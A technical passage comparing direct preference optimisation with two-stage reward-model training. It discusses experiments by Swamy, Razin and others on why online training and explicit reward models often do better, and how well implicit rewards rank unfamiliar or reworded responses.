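The task was to summarise Reddit posts, using data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on 117,000 example summaries. They then trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model from each fine-tuned model, using a single pass through the same roughly 93,000 preference pairs for both.

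The second stage used online DPO instead of PPO. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post in the preference dataset, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss and the same optimiser and settings, including $\beta = 0.05$. The policy that generated the summaries served as the reference. It generated all of them before this training began, so "online" here means one fresh batch, not continuous sampling.

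The two routes therefore differ only in their training pairs, and the second uses no extra human labels. Explicit reward models can also speed up reinforcement learning by producing widely spaced scores, but this design excludes that advantage because the DPO loss uses only the order of the two summaries, not their scores.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three training runs.

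| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training from the SFT model takes as many steps as one pass of DPO, but it scored 6.4 points higher on the smaller model and 5.9 points higher on the larger. Online training from the DPO policy takes as many steps as two passes of DPO, but it scored 7.1 points higher. So extra training does not explain the difference. A quirk in GPT-4o's judgements does not explain it either, because online training also reached a better value of the objective, which combines the fit to the preference data with the KL penalty. Swamy and colleagues had tuned offline DPO at length, and its scores were well above those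 in earlier papers.

The online pairs are less noisy than the human-labelled pairs, as well as newer, and this difference deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. Human labellers often disagree, whereas a reward model always ranks the same summaries in the same order. The best and worst of 25 summaries also usually differ more than two picked at random.

### Five explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that fresh samples from the policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that, by the data-processing inequality, the reward model's labels add no information about what people want. Fresh samples might still improve training in some other way, but anyone who believes this has to explain how.

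Another explanation is that offline DPO does not keep the policy close enough to the reference. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that it needs better coverage than online methods for this reason. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but cite several results that it cannot explain:

- adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it;
- SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks;
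- online training also wins on some tasks where staying near the reference is of little use.

They add that their own experiments used the same penalty for both methods. That point is weaker than it looks, because the penalty acted on different text. The offline summaries came from various older policies, while the online ones came from the policy at the start of training, so the online pairs better covered what that policy tends to write.

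The idea that online training is simply an easier optimisation problem is implausible here, since both methods minimise the same loss with the same optimiser. The extra pairs might still make a good solution easier to find, just as extra clues make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding the posts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs, and the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the idea, but it is not conclusive, because the first batch of pairs might already have supplied all the help that redundant pairs can give.

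The fourth explanation is that explicit reward models make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward model can learn a lot from comparisons in which routes that reach the exit beat many kinds of other routes, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. To test whether variety mattered for summaries, they removed it by having the SFT model write both summaries in every pair, with GPT-4o choosing the better one. Online training starting from the DPO policy still improved on that policy, so varied data cannot be the whole explanation.

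In the same experiment, however, online training from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. But if two-stage training does better because rewards are simple, it should have done better here too. Offline DPO had clean labels and fresh samples this time, so the tie fits better with the view that these account for much of the original advantage.

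The last of the five explanations is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a summary: an explicit reward model, the policy's log-probability without a reference, and DPO's implicit reward. One test measured how well each score predicted held-out human preferences on the same kind of summaries. The other was best-of-N, in which a policy writes N summaries and GPT-4o compares the highest-scoring one with a human-written summary.

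Explicit reward models did best on held-out preferences, followed by the log-probability and then DPO's implicit reward. The best-of-N results fell into the same order as N grew. So explicit reward models do generalise better to unfamiliar responses, but they are also better on familiar data, which this cannot explain. Swamy and colleagues conclude that better generalisation still leaves the source of the advantage unexplained.

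The best-of-N tests also showed that choosing among a DPO policy's summaries with its own implicit reward improved them. The policy had evidently learned more about quality than its typical samples reflected, although choosing with an explicit reward model still worked better.

### Searching fewer policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that two-stage training searches a smaller set of policies than DPO does. The first stage finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the second returns the policy that is optimal for that reward. Two-stage training can therefore return only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all the policies that the network can express.

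The earlier example of two-token responses, which open with "a" or "b" and end in "good" or "bad", shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the reward is some number $c$ if the response ends in "good" and zero otherwise, with $\beta = 1$. A learner that knows the reward has this form only has to estimate $c$. A policy has three free probabilities, and all of them change with $c$, starting from the reference's own values at $c = 0$:

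| $c$ | Probability of "a" | "good" after "a" | "good" after "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The optimal policies for such rewards form a curve through the three-dimensional space of all policies. Two-stage training stays on the curve because its reward has only one unknown. DPO may fit the noise in a small dataset by choosing a policy off the curve.

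Swamy and colleagues prove that, for any set of simple rewards, two-stage training returns the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for those rewards. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and that the reward set contains the implicit reward of the best-fitting of those policies. DPO would do just as well if it could restrict its search in the same way, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this other than fitting a reward first.

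The theorem does not explain why a reward model would find a simple reward. In the experiments, the reward model and the policy had almost the same network, so they could express about equally many functions. Standard learning theory bounds the number of examples needed by the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. If a class has $2^{1000}$ functions and $2^{20}$ of them are simple, then by this bound searching the whole class takes 50 times as many examples as searching only the simple ones. But by the same bound, a reward model and a policy need equally many examples if they search classes of the same size.

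The explanation therefore works only if the learner favours simple functions without having to rule out all the complicated ones. There is a good deal of evidence that neural networks do this. For example, gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and larger networks often generalise no worse than smaller ones. In a policy trained with DPO, the same tendency would favour simple token probabilities. In the example above, the simplest change might leave "a" at 0.50 and raise only the probability of "good", but the resulting policy is not optimal for any reward of the right form.

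### Tests where the advantage should disappear

Swamy and colleagues tested whether judging a summary is simpler than writing one by varying the size of the reward model and measuring its best-of-N performance. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Policies, by contrast, mostly improved with size, as the table of win rates shows. This is indirect evidence that judging is simpler, but noisy labels could also limit how much a larger reward model can learn.

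In their main tests, Swamy and colleagues created tasks where the gap should be small and checked whether the advantage of online training went away. If a response is a single token, the soft Q-function equals the reward, and a policy has nothing more to learn than a reward model. They came close to this with two-word summaries, limited to five tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and chose the winners. Online training from the DPO policy improved the win rate by only about 1 point.

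Another experiment used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a human-written one. To compute it exactly, a reward model would have to store the human summary of every post. A policy with the same store could copy the summary out, so judging a summary would be about as hard as writing one. Online training brought no improvement in this test. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

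Both results came out as predicted, but other things changed as well. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT model, which removes much of the difference between offline and online data. In both tests a machine labelled the pairs, so the offline labels were already consistent. A reward model that cannot see the human summary will also predict ROUGE-L poorly, which would make online training useless under almost any explanation. The best control is the experiment with full-length summaries labelled by GPT-4o, where the labels were also consistent but online training from the DPO policy still helped. This makes summary length a more likely cause of the two-word result.

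The effect of dataset size is harder to interpret. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage should vanish because the data would fully determine even a complicated policy. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points between offline DPO and online training from the SFT model. This is wider than the 6-point gaps in the main comparison, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Swamy and colleagues suggest that larger datasets lead to more complicated reward models, each still simpler than its optimal policy, and that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. That may be right, but a shrinking gap would also have supported the simpler-reward explanation, so the test does little to confirm it.

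### Does DPO avoid learning the generator?

Every policy corresponds to an implicit reward, and every reward to an optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues argue that this does not make them equally easy to learn, because computing the reward from the policy is much easier than the reverse. To get the implicit reward of a response from a policy, we add up the log-ratios of its tokens. To get the policy from a reward, we need the soft value of every prefix, which is infeasible to compute exactly for long responses.

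A policy and its soft Q-function, on the other hand, are easy to convert into each other. Swamy and colleagues conclude that anyone who fits a policy is fitting a Q-function, and that DPO therefore faces the full statistical difficulty of learning the generator. The argument combines theorems with empirical claims:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A policy's logits are the soft Q-values of some reward, up to a shift at each prefix | Theorem |
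| DPO fits the preference pairs by adjusting those logits | True by construction |
| DPO therefore learns a soft Q-function | Follows from the two claims above |
| Soft Q-functions are often more complicated than rewards | Empirical, and depends on the task and the reference |
| Networks need fewer comparisons to learn simpler functions | Empirical |
| DPO therefore needs more comparisons than a reward model | Follows only if both empirical claims hold |

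Complexity theory gives some support to the claim about Q-functions. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, there are problems whose solutions an efficient program can check but not find. But this concerns the worst case as problems grow, and summarising a Reddit post may not be such a problem. Shi and colleagues' task with two-token responses can also be reversed, so that the reward is complicated and the Q-function is simple.

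*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a short workshop paper, supports the argument with different evidence. It reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward, and that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones. It also reports that implicit reward models improve when their scores leave out the log-softmax, which converts logits into log-probabilities.

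The example with "good" and "bad" suggests why leaving out the log-softmax could help. Without normalisation, the token scores can be 0 for the first token and 2 for "good", whichever token came first. With normalisation, the log-ratios also depend on the first token, because they reflect the reference's probabilities. Without the log-softmax, the model doesn't have to represent this dependence. But the scores then no longer give the optimal policy, because applying them to the reference one token at a time would leave the probability of "a" at 0.50 instead of raising it to 0.80. The paper gives a different explanation, that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient.

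### Verifying without generating

In their 2025 paper on implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues challenge a related claim, that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because their policies must also learn to generate good ones. They consider tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even if its policy satisfies

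$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot \exp(\delta/\beta)$$

for every prompt. Suppose that the reference answers correctly once in a million attempts and $\delta/\beta = 5$. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the policy may be correct only about 1.5 times in 10,000 and still rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

The proof constructs the policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The log-ratios of correct and incorrect responses then differ by exactly $\delta/\beta$. The ranking is perfect because it depends on how the probabilities have changed from the reference, not on how large they are.

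Razin and colleagues extend the result to problems of growing size. They call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response falls no faster than polynomially with prompt length, so a reasonable number of attempts should produce one. If the reference policy is not an efficient generator, the policy behind a perfect implicit verifier need not be one either.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in every graph that has one. Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices and was paired with two orderings of those vertices, of which only the chosen one formed a Hamiltonian cycle. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 of these preference pairs, either as an explicit reward model or with the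 DPO loss, and tested it on 200 new graphs.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The figures are averages over three runs, and other graph sizes, edge densities, learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results. The implicit reward model ranked the test pairs slightly better than the explicit one, yet its policy did not generate a correct cycle for any training or test graph. This is a counterexample to the idea that an implicit reward model can rank responses well only if its policy generates them well.

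The experiment is less informative about how hard generation is. The policy made one attempt per graph, 1,200 in each run, so its true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.25%. A graph with 10 vertices has at most 181,440 possible cycles, which a computer can check almost instantly. The task becomes hard only as graphs grow, so the policy's failure on small graphs probably has more to do with what the training rewarded.

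### Two meanings of "generator"

The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 is the soft-optimal policy for a reward of $\delta$ for correct responses and zero for incorrect ones. Swamy and colleagues treat this policy as the generator because the second stage of training aims for it, but Razin and colleagues do not count a policy that succeeds 1.5 times in 10,000 as a generator. Theorem 1 therefore shows that the soft-optimal policy may itself seldom be correct, not that a DPO policy avoids learning it.

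How often the policy is correct depends on $\delta/\beta$. If a policy's implicit reward is at least $\delta$ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one, its odds of a correct response are at least $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times the reference's odds. For the policy in the proof, the odds are exactly this minimum. The table shows what the minimum implies for a reference that is correct once in a million, with Swamy and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05.

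| $\delta/\beta$ | Reward difference $\delta$ | How often people choose the correct response | Chance that the soft-optimal policy is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 62% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 68% | 77% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 73% | 99.8% |

Even if people choose correct responses over incorrect ones only 73% of the time, the ideal policy at this $\beta$ is almost always correct. A perfect implicit verifier must therefore also generate well, unless the penalty $\beta$ is large, preferences are weak or the reference policy has almost no chance of success.

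The ratio $\delta/\beta$ also determines how much planning the policy needs. With $\delta/\beta = 5$, a prefix that the reference would complete correctly once in a million times has a soft value of only $0.00015\beta$. The policy can treat it like a hopeless prefix and only needs to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at the end of the response. With $\delta/\beta = 20$, the same prefix has a soft value of $6.2\beta$, so the policy must increase its probability relative to a hopeless prefix by a factor of almost 500 over the reference. This requires recognising a promising start long before the response is complete.

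The Hamiltonian-cycle models used $\beta = 0.01$, so a margin of only 0.2 over all responses would have multiplied the odds of a correct cycle by 485 million, yet the models wrote no correct cycles. Pythia's initial chance of writing a cycle in the right format may have been extremely low. The models may also have learned to rank only the kind of responses in the dataset, while probability moved to text that appeared in none of the pairs, as in likelihood displacement. A dataset with one correct and one incorrect ordering per graph does not prevent this.

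Razin and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the accuracy of reward models, and that a generation-verification gap may still explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those from two-stage training. Their objection does weaken one part of Swamy and colleagues' case, the claim that explicit rewards predict held-out preferences better because they are simpler to learn. Razin and colleagues offer another explanation, that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in a response. The objection does not affect the policies' win rates, the two-word result or the theorem about restricted search.

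### Evidence from 2026

Later work has mostly tested whether fresh samples help, rather than whether simple rewards do. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on preference pairs made from the model's own responses, and improved it in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from aya-3B instead and everything else stayed the same, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes this difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. An explanation based on reward complexity does not predict this difference. The result supports the view that samples from the policy matter in themselves, which Swamy and colleagues had set aside on the grounds that such samples add no new information.

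*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proposes that online training learns quickly because its data improve along with its policy. Offline training learns slowly if the dataset covers the best policy's responses poorly. An online learner can use a first batch of comparisons to improve its policy, so the next batch covers those responses better, and the improvement compounds. The proof assumes that new labels follow people's true preferences exactly. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the new labels came from a reward model fitted to the old pairs. By the same argument, the policy would converge quickly on that model's preferences, including its mistakes. Better coverage can therefore explain why online training follows a reward model closely, but not why doing so beats fitting the human labels directly.

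*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO, which repeats the sampling and labelling, consistently beats the offline version. The labels come from an explicit preference model fitted to the offline pairs, much as in Swamy and colleagues' design. Because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, the paper proposes DP3O, an offline method that distils the explicit model's preferences into the policy. Such methods could help separate the two explanations. If the explicit model's labels on old responses are enough to match iterative training, the benefit comes from the reward model; if not, fresh samples also contribute to it.

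Reviews remain cautious about whether a simpler reward explains the advantage of two-stage training. Zeng and colleagues attribute the advantage to both the policy's fresh samples and the explicit reward model's ability to generalise. They also cite a proof that two-stage training can return only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. This resembles the restricted search that Swamy and colleagues describe, but here DPO has extra solutions because the data leave some responses uncompared, which would be true however complicated the reward was. *DDO-RM* (2026), which builds on Shi and colleagues' theory, notes that the largest theoretical advantages of learning a reward before a policy come from stylised constructions. It relies only on the weaker claim that a learned reward can be statistically simpler than the policy in some settings.

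If Swamy and colleagues' explanation is right, the advantage of online training should grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by AI agents. This prediction could distinguish their explanation from the others, but their experiment with two-word summaries covers only very short tasks. A clean test on longer tasks would have to increase the task length while keeping the reward, the quality of the labels and the source of the samples the same.

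## How well implicit rewards rank responses they were not trained on

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This matters even to developers who never run reinforcement learning, because they use rewards to choose among responses, label new preference pairs and filter training data. Most of these uses involve scoring text the reward model was not trained on.

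Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. A tie counts as half, so a model that gives every response the same score has an accuracy of 0.5. If the labels are noisy, even a perfect reward model has an accuracy below 1. For pairs with a reward difference of 1, it agrees with 73% of the labels.

### Log-ratios and raw probabilities

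A DPO-trained policy can rank responses by its implicit reward, which compares its probabilities with the reference policy's, or by its probabilities alone. The two rankings can disagree completely. In the example with responses A, B and C, where C has the highest reward and A the lowest, the soft-optimal probabilities at $\beta = 5$ are 0.43 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.26 for C. Ranking by these probabilities gets all three pairs wrong, while ranking by the implicit reward gets them all right.

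Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured accuracy by the raw probability of each response, because developers sample from the policy and not from the log-ratio. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one validation set, Zephyr 7B, Tülu 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40–42%. People tend to choose longer responses, which are less probable. Adjusting for length raised the scores to 53–54%.

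These models were far from the optimum of their training objective. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would have given median accuracies of 93–99% over a range of $\beta$ values, without the length adjustment. To explain the shortfall, they proved that the trained policy gives the chosen response in a pair the higher probability only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Here $c$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's under the reference model.

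The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has to fall to 0.31 before a wrongly ranked pair changes order if $c = 10$, and to 0.007 if $c = 50$. Values of $c$ this large are ordinary for long responses, as in Yang and colleagues' data. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the loss fell steadily, but fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had changed order by the point of lowest validation loss.

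The implicit reward may still rank responses well, since it can be right on every pair that the raw probability gets wrong. In the experiments, raw ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rose together early in training. Later, the accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. For DPO models, the accuracies in the rest of this section use the implicit reward unless stated otherwise.

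### The first comparisons with explicit reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) tested public reward models on pairs with a verified better answer, covering chat, safety and reasoning. The best explicit model scored 89.0 overall, and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO scored 76.1. The difference was larger on test sets from older preference datasets, where the three Tülu 2 models scored between 47.7 and 52.8, close to chance, and the leading explicit models scored between 71 and 75. Some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources, but the Starling model, which had not, still scored 71.4.

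In contrast, a second benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), found that the DPO models it tested did better than comparable explicit reward models. It tested nearly 40 reward models on small changes in content and on distracting changes in style. But public models differ in their base model, size and training data, so neither benchmark isolates the effect of how the reward is computed.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference data, starting both from the same instruction-tuned model (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B). The data came from UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, or comparisons from a chatbot arena. They then tested each model on new preference pairs from the same source and on five other datasets.

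On the familiar collection, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, which is effectively a tie. On the other datasets it won more than 90%. These datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using Gemma 2B:

- To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had compared.
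- To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared.

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model in both cases. Across all five settings, its accuracy outside the training distribution was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

### A comparison from 2026

The explicit model also did better on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of whether reward models adjust to what a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. Each response is paired with a prompt for which it is the best of the four. For example, in an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses.

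The explicit reward model and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B share a base model. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. When choosing the best of four responses, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, compared with 25% by chance. The explicit model did better in all four subject areas, and its rankings changed less when Zhou and Li reworded the prompts. This comparison is less closely controlled than Lin and colleagues' experiments, because the two models may have been trained on different preference data.

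A scorer that needed no further training did better than the DPO model here. Zhou and Li summed the log-probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to a response's tokens, weighting early tokens more heavily, and this ranked 61.3% of pairs correctly. The comparison is loose because the base models differ, but the result has a plausible explanation. An ordinary language model already gives a legal definition a higher probability when the prompt is a request for one. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes the reference's information about which answer fits the prompt and leaves only what DPO changed.

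### How one training pair affects another response

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues examined how one training step on a preference pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the answer simple, they assumed that the network's hidden representations (its internal activations $h$) stay fixed. Training an explicit reward model then changes only the weights of its single output, while training an implicit one changes only the unembedding matrix, which holds a list of weights for each vocabulary token.

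For the explicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big[h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the usual weight on the pair, the model's current probability that the rejected response is preferred. The reward rises if the representation of the new response is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The words themselves do not appear in the formula. Two responses with the same meaning and different wording should have similar representations, so training on one should also help the other.

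For the implicit reward, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training responses. Up to terms of order $\eta^2$, the change is

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \big[S(y^+) - S(y^-)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k} \sum_{l} \rho_{kl}(v)\; h(\bar x, \bar y_{<k}) \cdot h(x, v_{<l})$$

Here $v$ stands for either training response, $k$ runs over the tokens of $\bar y$ and $l$ over those of $v$. The products now compare the prefixes before each token instead of the whole responses. The coefficient depends on the tokens:

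$$\rho_{kl}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\, \pi(a \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms.

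Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. In the training pair, "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one. For the explicit model, let the representations of the four answers be (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.4), so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The table leaves out the common factors in front of each formula.

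| Answer | $\rho$ with "yes" | $\rho$ with "no" | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| certainly | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| nope | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

The explicit reward of "certainly" rises almost as much as that of "yes", and the explicit reward of "nope" falls with that of "no". The implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the model has learned to prefer "yes" to "no" but has learned nothing about "certainly" and "nope".

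### Why accuracy can stay at chance on new tokens

The equal changes for "certainly" and "nope" are a case of a general theorem. Razin and colleagues assume that:

- the hidden representations are fixed;
- all training responses are single tokens;
- both kinds of model can rank every training pair correctly;
- the step size is small enough for gradient descent to converge.

Both models then learn to rank the training pairs perfectly. But the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step on pairs of single tokens that never appeared as training responses, regardless of the hidden representations.

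In the proof, each token has its own row of weights in the unembedding matrix. A training pair changes only the rows of its two tokens, so any two unseen tokens keep their original scores. The softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels in the comparison, so their implicit rewards are always equal.

The explicit model applies a single list of weights to every response, and gradient descent moves these weights towards the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the representations. If they don't place "certainly" near "yes", the explicit model has no advantage.

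The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that representations stay fixed. In real training the whole network changes, and training does affect unseen tokens. In the experiments on likelihood displacement, training a model to answer "Yes" mostly raised the probability of other spellings of "yes", which the theorem rules out. Razin and colleagues accept that a changing network adds terms to the formulas, and rely on experiments to show that these terms do not outweigh the effect.

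### Rewording the responses

Their controlled experiment used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement in another four. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four small models on 80 prompts, then tested them on the original wordings and on new ones with the same meanings. These are averages over the models and three runs:

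| Wording | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1 | 1 |
| New | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| New | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than chance. The implicit reward ranked nearly all the new pairs backwards, which the single-token theorem does not predict. The reason may be that it had learned to penalise "My" as an opening word. Both new ways of agreeing begin with "My response would be". In the training data, two of the four ways of disagreeing began with "My judgement", and no way of agreeing began with "My". Other wordings might therefore have given a less extreme figure. But the explicit models had the same cue in their training data and were not misled by it, so the result still supports the explanation.

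Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data, using either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 preserved the meaning.

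| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
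| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit reward is more accurate on reworded responses, as the theory predicts. But rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by 4.4, so the gap was wider on the original responses. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test pairs also change the wording, since they express similar content to the training pairs in different tokens. That is reasonable, but it means the UltraFeedback results do not show whether the implicit reward does worse because it is sensitive to wording or because it is less accurate in general.

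In the RewardMATH results, two rewards that were equally good on familiar problems scored 0.988 and 0.515 on another set of mathematics problems. But this test changes more than the wording. Each of RewardBench's mathematics pairs contains a reference answer and an incorrect answer generated by a model, so the two answers differ in source as well as correctness.

For models trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ahead by almost 10 points. Sensitivity to wording does not explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. One possible explanation is that a score that reacts strongly to single tokens helps on the code pairs, many of which differ in only one or two tokens, as *RewardBench* notes. This would also fit the better results of DPO models on the small content changes in *RM-Bench*.

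The results also look inconsistent with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones on familiar data but worse on other datasets. Part of the difference is in which other datasets were used. Lin and colleagues used chat, summaries and answers to questions, and moving between datasets of these kinds is closer to a change of wording than moving from chat to mathematics.

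### Ruling out other causes

Two other differences between implicit and explicit rewards might explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on the representations of every unfinished prefix, which may not yet reflect what the response will mean, while an explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished response. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference's log-probability. Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the representations at every token, and implicit models without a reference, but the gap remained in both cases. Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment had already shown that an implicit reward can rank well even when its policy cannot generate correct answers.

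A third type of reward model, the generative reward model, helps to locate the cause. It reads a prompt and a response, judges whether the response is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It computes this probability with the same unembedding matrix and softmax as a DPO policy, yet it handled the new wordings in the controlled experiment perfectly and was more robust to rewording than the implicit reward on real data. The output layer as such is therefore not the problem. The implicit reward differs in that it scores a response by the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

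### Leaving out the softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that implicit rewards improve when their scores leave out the softmax, and the formula for $\rho$ suggests another reason why. The last three terms of $\rho$ come from the softmax. Without it, only the first remains, so the coefficient is one for identical tokens and zero for all others.

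In the example, the changes for "yes", "certainly", "nope" and "no" become 1, 0, 0 and −1. Training on "yes" no longer lowers the score of "certainly", but "certainly" and "nope" still tie, so with fixed representations the accuracy on unseen single tokens stays at 0.5. The softmax cancels when comparing one-word answers to the same prompt, so removing it doesn't change their ranking. Removing it can change the ranking of longer responses, because the softmax divides by a different total at each prefix.

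By this reasoning, leaving out the softmax should reduce the harm that training does to synonyms, but it would not teach the model that they are synonyms. The modified score suits methods that use a log-ratio only for scoring, and the workshop paper names PRIME as one that could benefit.

### Labelling new pairs with a model's own reward

A DPO policy can label its own training data. In DICE, a method from 2024, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward become a new preference pair for another round of DPO. This requires no new human labels or separate reward model.

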